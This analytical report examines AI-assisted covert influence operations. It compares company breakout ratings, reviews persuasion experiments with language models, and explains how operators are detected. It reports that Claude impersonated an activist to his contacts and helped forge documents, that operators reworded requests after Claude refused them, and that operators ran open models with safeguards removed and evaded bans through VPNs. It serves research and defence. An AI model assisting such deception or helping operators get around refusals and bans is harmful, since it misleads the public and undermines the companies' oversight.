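In the table, the ratings for the Burke Institute and the 2024 operations are OpenAI's, and the rest are Anthropic's.

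| Category | Operation | What the company saw of its spread |
|---|---|---|
| One | Political posts in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Two | LKM's news network | Its own websites and matching X accounts, with no breakout |
| Two | Malaysian election platform | Several platforms, with no breakout into authentic communities |
| Two | MEK-aligned network | The exile council's own media and amplifier accounts |
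| Two | IUVM, Iran | A website and small social media accounts |
| Two or lower | The other four operations of May 2024 | No breakout into authentic communities |
| Three, lower end | International Burke Institute | Several platforms, with some signs of breakout |
| Three | Three Iranian institutions | Sympathetic channels on Eitaa and other platforms |
| Three | Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Matching videos on several channels across three platforms |
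| Three | Emirati campaign | Several social media platforms |
| Four | Radio Lengo Songo | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| No rating | Copy for Sputnik and RT | Publication and broadcast by established outlets |

These categories don't rank the operations reliably, because the two companies apply Categories Two and Three differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as activity on several platforms with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences, which is close to Nimmo's definition. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three but found no evidence that its videos had reached a wider audience. That operation would be Category Two by Nimmo's definition, and Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two because it lacked breakout.

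The Iranian and Emirati ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic said it would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy to rate the Emirati campaign a four, but that doesn't explain why it rated the campaign higher than a two.

Anthropic was also inconsistent in grading operations that had their own broadcasters. The MEK-aligned network could use the exile council's television, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic counted these as the network's own media and put the operation in Category Two. It put the Bangui operation in Category Four, even though Wagner had founded Radio Lengo Songo. Nimmo's Category Four describes a message that crosses into the mainstream media from somewhere else, and the Bangui operators already had a radio station. The local news outlets that carried the material and the airtime on the national broadcaster are stronger grounds for the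 grade.

A grade covers a whole operation, including the parts that no chatbot wrote. Social media posts from the Burke Institute operation typically had few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote most of what they published.

Anthropic says that the Kenyan posts reached no real people. But it also lists local influencers among the accounts that spread them, and influencers usually have some real followers, so it would be safer to say that the posts reached very few real people.

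### Why broadcasters did better than fake accounts

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement, and the content with the widest authentic reach was distributed by state media. A new account on X starts with no followers, and the platform may close it before it gets any. Radio listeners tune in out of habit, so an item can reach them even if they don't look for it or share it. An operator who supplies copy to a broadcaster can use the audience the broadcaster has built over years.

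Newspapers offer the same advantage. In February 2025, OpenAI said the Spanish articles were the first long anti-American pieces it had seen a Chinese operator succeed in planting in mainstream Latin American media. The bylines named an individual and sometimes a Chinese company.

An outlet's total audience is much larger than the audience for most of its items. The one exact match that Anthropic found for a Sputnik Moldova post had 2,090 views on Telegram. Anthropic gives no audience figures for Radio Lengo Songo or for the copy that aired in Russia, so it infers reach from the kind of outlet. The chatbot may also have added little, because Sputnik and RT would have filled the space anyway, probably with a similar message from a human writer.

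Among covert accounts, too, a small minority has most of the audience. For *More sophistication, less slop*, analysts at Two Six Technologies trained machine-learning models to recognise undeclared pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in data from 2024 to 2026. According to HEAL Security's summary of the findings, the typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of real followers and acted as hubs for the others.

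Even the hubs averaged only 17 to 22 engagements per post, or about one per thousand followers for an account with 20,000. Two Six identified the accounts with its own models, which may have flagged some real people who hold such views. The figures also don't separate AI-written posts from the rest.

### Looking for the output in public

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that people running information operations had used Gemini to help with articles, visual material and code. It had not identified the results in public, and it said none of these attempts had given the campaigns breakthrough capabilities. In October 2024 OpenAI also saw no evidence that its models had led to meaningful breakthroughs in building "viral audiences".

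Google runs YouTube and the most widely used search engine, so it would have had a good chance of finding material that operators published widely and unchanged. It could more easily have missed text that an operator had rewritten, translated or posted in a closed messaging group. Google also notes that people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political material for physical media, such as printed posters. An internet search would miss a poster unless somebody photographed it.

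In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined how AI was used in nine campaigns that researchers at their firm, Graphika, or elsewhere had already documented. They concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but that the content was low quality and, judging by publicly visible engagement, had limited organic reach.

Doppelganger often failed to attract readers beyond existing pro-Kremlin communities. Operation Undercut, another pro-Russian campaign, posted AI cartoons and videos about President Sandu on TikTok and X during Moldova's 2025 election, with no apparent success. A Chinese network called "Falsos Amigos" used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN for 11 websites. The sites hid the source of the articles, but some of the pictures still had the CGTN logo on them.

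Poor quality doesn't fully explain the small audiences, since real users reposted the flawed Chinese AI pictures of 2023. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also discuss leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which describe a more ambitious system that profiles users and tailors messages to them with AI. The researchers had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in operation.

Two of their nine cases fit the general finding less well. "Shadow Play", a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had produced more than 4,500 videos and collected 120 million views (about 27,000 per video) and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy doubt that this audience was organic, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The lack of genuine comments is a good reason for suspicion, but most viewers never comment, so it can't show how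 many views were real. On the Breakout Scale, a network that stayed on YouTube would normally rank no higher than Category Two, however many people watched it.

The other case is CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say its posts received minimal engagement, but also report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, considered its visibility very high. They don't reconcile the two assessments. Both could be right if other people repeated CopyCop's stories without linking to its posts, because engagement on those posts would then understate how far the stories spread.

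### What happens when people do read it

The DCWeekly survey used the measure of persuasion from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment from December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. The researchers took six short articles, each on a different subject, from covert campaigns probably backed by the Russian or Iranian state, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write three new articles on each subject. Each of the 8,221 American participants read about two of the subjects and rated the main claim for each. They rated the claims for the other four subjects without reading anything about them.

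Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim. Agreement was 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's articles. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended point, and without them agreement was 45.6 per cent, no longer significantly below the figure for the original. With a better-written prompt, agreement among readers of GPT-3's articles was 46.4 per cent.

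Goldstein and colleagues also report that a propagandist who improved the prompt and then picked the best of three articles on each subject could reach 52.7 per cent, more than the real propaganda. This comparison favours the model because the researchers chose the best articles after seeing how participants had responded, which a propagandist couldn't do before publishing.

Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The choice of topics helps explain why the effects were so large. Few Americans would have known whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the border wall with Mexico, and many participants may have believed the only article they had read about it. They gave their ratings soon after reading, and the researchers told them at the end where the articles came from, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would have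 lasted. The DCWeekly survey by Wack and colleagues, which used more recent material, also found AI-written articles about as persuasive as the ones they replaced.

A conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion on the issue before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. These are gains of 41 and 52 per cent, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, between 36 and 42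 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

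A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when researchers added a second model to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. An operator who has lost access to commercial chatbots could in principle do the same, but the researchers trained the second model on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, which few operators are likely to have.

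*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, who included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In three experiments, British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either a model or a person, without being told which. The figures below are percentage-point changes in agreement, compared with a neutral chat about a non-political subject.

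| Human persuaders | Their effect | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that showed them how their earlier conversations had gone and what the model would have said in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap, though the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

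The models' advantage came mainly from how much they could write. They produced an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

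In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, but deciding what to do with a pound is much less serious than voting.

The effects were much smaller when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

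### Why the experiments do not carry over directly

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers supplied the text and paid them for their time. The political conversations of 2026 lasted a median of 14 minutes. An operator posting in a social media feed can't count on holding a reader's attention for even a few seconds. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues called this a "critical bottleneck", because it is unclear whether people will keep up demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

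Better writing makes little difference if few people read it. A hypothetical post that reaches 300 people and shifts each of them by 7 points, about as much as a 200-word message did in the 2025 experiments, produces a total shift of 2,100 points. A radio item that shifts 100,000 listeners by a tenth of a point each produces a total of 10,000. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that exposure to digital content usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a propagandist may gain more from finding an audience than from improving the text.

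Most operations also publish in a less persuasive form. The comments that ChatGPT wrote for the Philippine marketing firm usually had no more than ten words, too few to include the many facts that made the models so effective. Models limited to short, slow messages still moved opinion by nearly ten points, but over a conversation of about six turns with someone who kept replying.

Participants in the experiments heard an argument from only one side, and the control groups heard none. People who follow a real election also hear replies from opponents, journalists and relatives, which may cancel part of the effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how persuasive a text can be on its own than of how much a real campaign will change people's minds.

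### Does low engagement mean no effect?

Low engagement is good evidence that an operation did not greatly change public opinion. It is weaker evidence that the operation would have stayed unsuccessful, or that it had no effect on the people it targeted.

Early bans explain some of the small audiences. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so those operations' figures don't indicate how they would have done after another year. But other operators have had years. Researchers have tracked Spamouflage since 2019, and Meta was already removing Doppelganger's accounts in 2022. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still considered the organic reach of both campaigns limited in 2025.

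Some operators don't need to reach many people. The MEK-aligned network held private conversations with one activist's contacts, and the Emirati operator wrote testimony for two speakers to give to diplomats at the UN. If one contact revealed who else was in his group, or one delegate changed her position, engagement figures would not show it. There is no evidence that either happened, and Anthropic does not report whether the activist's contacts changed their minds.

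Of the reported operations, the MEK-aligned network most resembles the experiments on conversation, and it may have been more persuasive in one respect. Participants in the experiments talked to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. The activist's contacts presumably thought they were talking to someone they knew, so the impostor had the activist's credibility as well as the model's help with writing, a combination the researchers did not test.

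Repeated messages might also have a gradual effect that no single post would show. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea on 1,200 people with posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and the other about COVID-19. Some participants saw posts that repeated the same wording, as many campaigns do. Others saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a control group saw other posts.

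The paraphrased posts slightly raised participants' estimates of how widely other people accepted the campaigns' general story. They had no significant effect on what participants themselves believed, and on most measures their effects did not differ significantly from those of the identical posts. Belief in the exact claims did rise more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the result barely reached statistical significance. Most participants already thought the claims were false, and repetition tends to work best on claims people are unsure about.

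People often take other people's opinions as a guide, so a false impression that many people agree could still matter later. But Dash and colleagues did not follow participants over months of exposure. The steep decline in the 2026 conversation experiments suggests that an operator would have to keep reaching the same people to maintain an effect. Generating more versions of a message won't persuade people who see none of them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

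A fake news site can also influence people who never visit it. A search engine may include the site in its results, and a chatbot that searches the web may use it in an answer, particularly when few other pages cover the subject. LKM designed its articles to rise in search rankings, but Anthropic does not say where they ranked. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy warn that such campaigns could "poison" language models in the long term, but they report no test of chatbots' answers.

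A researcher could test for this fairly simply by putting the same questions to several chatbots each week and recording whether the answers repeated a claim from a known fake site. The closest figure that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which found AI-generated images in 25 per cent of TikTok's top search results. That figure covers AI images of every kind, and most may have nothing to do with influence operations.

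## How are the operations found, and what do the reports miss?

AI companies find influence operations by noticing patterns in how an account uses a chatbot, matching the chatbot's output to text online and following up on tips from outsiders. These methods can expose an account even if each of its requests looked innocent. However, they can't show how many operations companies miss, and those operations may use pretexts more or less often than the ones companies catch.

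### From one account to an operation

Anthropic says how it first came across each of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report.

| First lead | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tip from outside researchers | Radio station in Bangui |
| Tip from OpenAI | Political posts in Kenya |
| Anthropic's automatic or other "internal detections" | Malaysian election platform; copy for Russian state media |
| Anthropic's own investigations | LKM's news network; three Iranian institutions; fabricated news in Bangladesh; MEK-aligned network; Emirati campaign |

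Anthropic trains its systems to recognise signs that someone is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. It doesn't list the signs, presumably because operators would then avoid them, but its cases suggest that repetition is one. An operator who feeds the answers into software needs the same format every time, so their requests tend to vary less than those of people who write for themselves. Investigators can search for other accounts that make the same unusual request, even if the names and locations differ.

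Investigators can also look for the chatbot's text online. In the "Fish Food" case, this showed OpenAI how much the publishing account mattered. Of six tweets generated from a single prompt, one got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827.

Websites and social media pages provide further clues. LKM's supposedly independent news sites once published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other, and the sites' shared hosting led Anthropic to a single Claude account. In "Trolling Stone", the campaign about an alleged cult leader, the operators' Facebook pages posed as Argentine news outlets. Facebook's information showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed some of the pages, and OpenAI had traced ChatGPT users to the same three countries.

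Investigators can search for details that appear in operators' work reports. The status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi contained a hashtag that led OpenAI to an X account. In January 2025 the account had posted nine replies attacking the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It then posted nothing until November, when it attacked Takaichi. This suggests that the same people ran both campaigns, but it doesn't prove it, because people buy and sell accounts. For example, OpenAI found that a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower", part of the Russian "No Bell" operation, had once been called "Farmtown5" and had probably come from an unrelated supplier.

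### Why a pretext can work once and still fail

A pretext that is believable for one email may not fit the rest of the user's work, which an investigator can examine.

OpenAI describes a case that looks more like an attempt to recruit spies than an influence operation. The users asked ChatGPT for emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to give paid advice to a consultancy in Hong Kong. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these requests resembled ordinary recruitment. But the users typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland business hours. They also asked where American federal offices were, and one wanted help installing face-swapping software. Any one of these details could be innocent, since plenty of people from the mainland work in Hong Kong, but together they made the recruitment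 story hard to believe. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

A single careless request can also reveal the purpose of earlier ones that looked ordinary. The "Trolling Stone" users had ChatGPT translate articles into Argentine Spanish, which a newspaper might do. Then the user in Pakistan asked for help with instructions requiring 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates.

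A more careful operator could use separate accounts for separate tasks, keep internal documents away from the chatbot and maintain the same cover story for months. That would take effort and make the chatbot less useful as an office assistant. Investigators can also misread innocent behaviour. An honest advertising agency may use a VPN, reuse templates and order posts in bulk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its threat reports how many such customers it has banned by mistake.

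### Which cases reach the reports

An operation appears in a company's threat report only if its operators used that company's model and the company noticed them and chose to publish the case. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes scam and hacking networks, and excludes any that OpenAI stopped but didn't report.

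Neither company estimates how many operations it has missed, but the cases that began with tips give some indication of what can go undetected. The operator in Bangui used Claude for a daily broadcasting operation, and Anthropic identified the network only after All Eyes On Wagner contacted it. This was the only one of Anthropic's cases to reach Category Four on the Breakout Scale, so even an operation that important could evidently continue for some time without the company recognising it.

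Google's study of Gemini has a different bias. Its analysts began with groups they already tracked, so they would have missed a new group.

The bias matters particularly for pretexts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 operations (30 per cent) use pretexts and the other 700 make plain requests. The share of found operations that use pretexts depends on how easily investigators find each kind. All the figures below are invented.

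| Assumption | Operations with pretexts found | Plain operations found | Share of found operations with pretexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretexts hide operations well | 30 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 10% |
| Pretexts make no difference | 75 of 300 | 175 of 700 | 30% |
| Pretexts attract attention | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 63% |

The reports could understate or overstate how common pretexts are. They may understate it because operators who openly call their work fake news are easier to recognise than those who pretend to study it. They may overstate it because a refusal may lead a company to examine an account, and the operators in Bangui and Malaysia softened their requests after Claude had objected. The small number of elaborate pretexts in the reports is therefore reasonable evidence about the operations that companies catch, but much weaker evidence about operations in general.

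### What the companies have at stake

A threat report is also publicity for the company that writes it. Customers and governments will be more reassured to read that the company found and stopped serious misuse before it did much harm than to read an estimate of how much misuse it missed.

OpenAI's interests are clearest in its June 2026 report on the Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI rated the activity Category One but devoted a whole report to it, in which it called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and presented its own products as "democratic AI". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

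The finding may still be correct. OpenAI notes that researchers had already documented covert Chinese campaigns against foreign rare-earth companies, including one in 2022 against a processing plant that Lynas Rare Earths planned to build in Texas. A company's interests give readers more reason to question which cases it chose and how it interpreted them than to suspect that it invented the posts. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish details that embarrass them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that Claude had impersonated a real activist to his own contacts and helped forge government documents.

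Companies sometimes claim more in their publicity than their evidence supports. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter introducing the February 2026 threat report, OpenAI said that measuring China's operations "by likes and retweets" missed the point. That is fair for the harassment of dissidents, which can do harm without an audience, but much of the full report's evidence for such harm came from one user's own status reports.

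### An outside check in the Central African Republic

Of Anthropic's nine cases, the Bangui case has the best outside support. All Eyes On Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 pages of leaked documents from Politology, the Russian influence organisation that Anthropic linked to the user. The Continent, an African newspaper, obtained the documents and shared them with media partners.

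The leaked documents show what Politology was doing in the country before Anthropic's investigation. In May 2024 armed Wagner men detained Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation. Three days later Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline calling him an American spy. According to the documents, Politology paid $22,750 for 39 articles about his case between June and October, or about $583 each. It spent more than $1.5 million on influence in the country between January and October 2024.

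*Propaganda machine*, by the international journalists' network Forbidden Stories, reports that the leaked documents describe the station as a key player in the Russian campaign. According to the documents, nearly $100,000 was set aside in May 2024, partly to run the station. The station had dismissed an earlier Forbidden Stories investigation as "false allegations".

The leak also provides some of the evidence that Anthropic left out about the role of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) found repeated references in the organisation's internal documents to "assistance from the SVR". One proposal was to use this help to place Russian agents of influence in the leadership of the UN mission. The references support a close connection with the SVR, but they don't show that it controlled the organisation.

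These investigations confirm much more about the organisation than about its use of AI. All Eyes On Wagner doesn't mention chatbots, and the spending it describes took place in 2024. It identifies a Russian media manager who worked for Politology in the country. Anthropic describes its user as Politology's media coordinator in Bangui but doesn't name the person, so readers can't tell whether the two are the same.

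The sources also overlap, since All Eyes On Wagner had helped Anthropic with its investigation and the three outlets seem to rely on the same leak. Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* provides more independent evidence. It is based on the testimony of Ephrem Yalike, a journalist who worked with the Russians and later fled. He described cash payments, hidden intermediaries and intimidation. His account supports the leaked documents' description of a paid propaganda network, but it can't show which scripts Claude wrote.

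### CopyCop and models that no company watches

Researchers can learn a lot about an operation without seeing its chatbot accounts. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve fake American, British and French news sites with close technical ties to DCWeekly. The sites reused security certificates, designs and made-up authors. Some pictures had Russian filenames that led the researchers to the original articles on the Russian site Gazeta.ru. The sites posted new articles automatically every hour and had published more than 19,000 by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's.

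More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model, which was to rewrite French news with a slant against President Macron's government. In other articles, the model had added a note about which politicians and countries it was supposed to favour. These leftovers are valuable because outsiders can read them directly instead of relying on an AI company's summary. They contain a plain request for a biased rewrite, with no fictional scene or false job, which fits the pattern in the companies' reports. But they come from one careless network, and its operators may have given other instructions that were never published.

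In 2024 Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, found signs that CopyCop was using OpenAI's models. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the operators had very likely begun running their own models, probably versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 altered to remove its safeguards.

The researchers based this on several clues:

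- In one article, the model gave January 2023 as the limit of its knowledge, which is close to the date for a version of Llama.
- A server linked to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the network, had a login page for software that people use with their own models.
- Dougan told French television that he ran his own models, and the programme showed code for doing so.

Models often get this date wrong, so the first clue is weak and the exact version remains a guess. Dougan's statement is better evidence that he ran some model himself. Recorded Future also cites the Washington Post and the US Treasury, which reported that Russian military intelligence had paid for his servers. In 2024 Dougan denied that his websites were part of a Russian influence operation.

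Dougan may have switched models because of the Western ones' politics. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and said Russia needed models trained from its own perspective. Whatever his reason, AI companies can't see the prompts of operators who run their own models, so threat reports will overrepresent those who still use commercial chatbots.

Running a private model also has a drawback, because removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, according to Recorded Future. CopyCop published articles that included model output stating that the task was unclear, which helped researchers find the operation. A more competent operator with the same equipment would be harder to detect.

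CopyCop had set up more than 300 sites in 2025 by September. As at DCWeekly, most of the AI-written text was probably filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found little or no amplification of the new AI-generated articles, but the company reported in 2025 that the network's targeted stories regularly attracted real engagement. Other researchers disagree about CopyCop's reach, perhaps partly because they are judging different parts of the network. Recorded Future also has a commercial interest, and its June 2024 report recommends the company's own products for tracking the network.

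Google had the opposite problem in its May 2026 report, with requests to Gemini but no published results to match them. The findings the press reported from its November edition did not include any such results either.

### Changing models and coming back

The user behind "No Bell" had ChatGPT write image prompts for Gemini and alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI could read the articles and Google could presumably see the image requests, but neither company's own records would have covered the whole operation.

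It is also unclear why operators choose one model over another. The Chinese users who attacked American data centres could have used Chinese open-weight models, as the "cyber special operations" reportedly did. OpenAI said it could not determine why they used an American one. They may have preferred its English or had other accounts that nobody found.

Some operators return after a ban or move to another company. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders on its service led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. Without such tips, a company could mistake someone banned elsewhere for a new customer. According to Anthropic, operators used VPNs, registered with foreign phone numbers, and reached Claude through other companies' services that masked their IP addresses.

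Companies try to recognise an operator's habits as well as the account. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to return and has built detection based on how the operation worked. This will help if the operator runs the same program again, but the operator could easily change the number of headlines in each batch. It would be harder to change the audience, the political aim and the need for a constant supply of stories.

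### What would make the record testable

Companies already share some evidence. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's websites and offers the full list separately, so outsiders can check that the sites existed and belonged together, but not that Claude wrote the articles. An AI company could let approved researchers submit suspicious text and tell them only whether its model had produced it, without revealing the user. The service would often fail on text that someone had rewritten or translated. It would also need strict limits, because a government could otherwise use it to investigate an anonymous critic.

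It would also help if companies published how many accounts they banned for influence operations, how many of those bans they reversed on appeal, and how many cases began with outside tips. They could also give researchers confidential access to a random sample of the banned accounts, with personal details removed. The researchers could then count how often operators gave a false purpose, the real one or none. They could estimate this much better from a random sample than from a selection of the most remarkable cases.

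To estimate how many operations everyone has missed, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose an AI company and a social network separately list the operations that used a particular chatbot and posted on that network. If one list has 30 operations, the other has 20 and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is:

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 different operations, so about 20 would be missing from both. The method assumes that the investigators worked independently and that each operation was equally easy to find. Tips between companies increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is also too low if some operations are so careful that neither side has much chance of finding them.

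A company could test its own detection more directly by hiring outsiders to run mock operations without telling its investigators. Half the testers would use pretexts, and none would publish the text. If the investigators caught 5 of 50 operations with pretexts and 20 of 50 without, the detection rates would be 10 and 40 per cent.

Investigators could use those rates to correct the count from real accounts. If they had found 30 real operations with pretexts and 280 without, dividing by the detection rates would give about 300 and 700. Operations with pretexts would then make up about 30 per cent of the total, three times their share of the detected cases. The accuracy of the correction would depend on how closely the testers imitated real operators, who may be more patient or more careless than people hired for a test.
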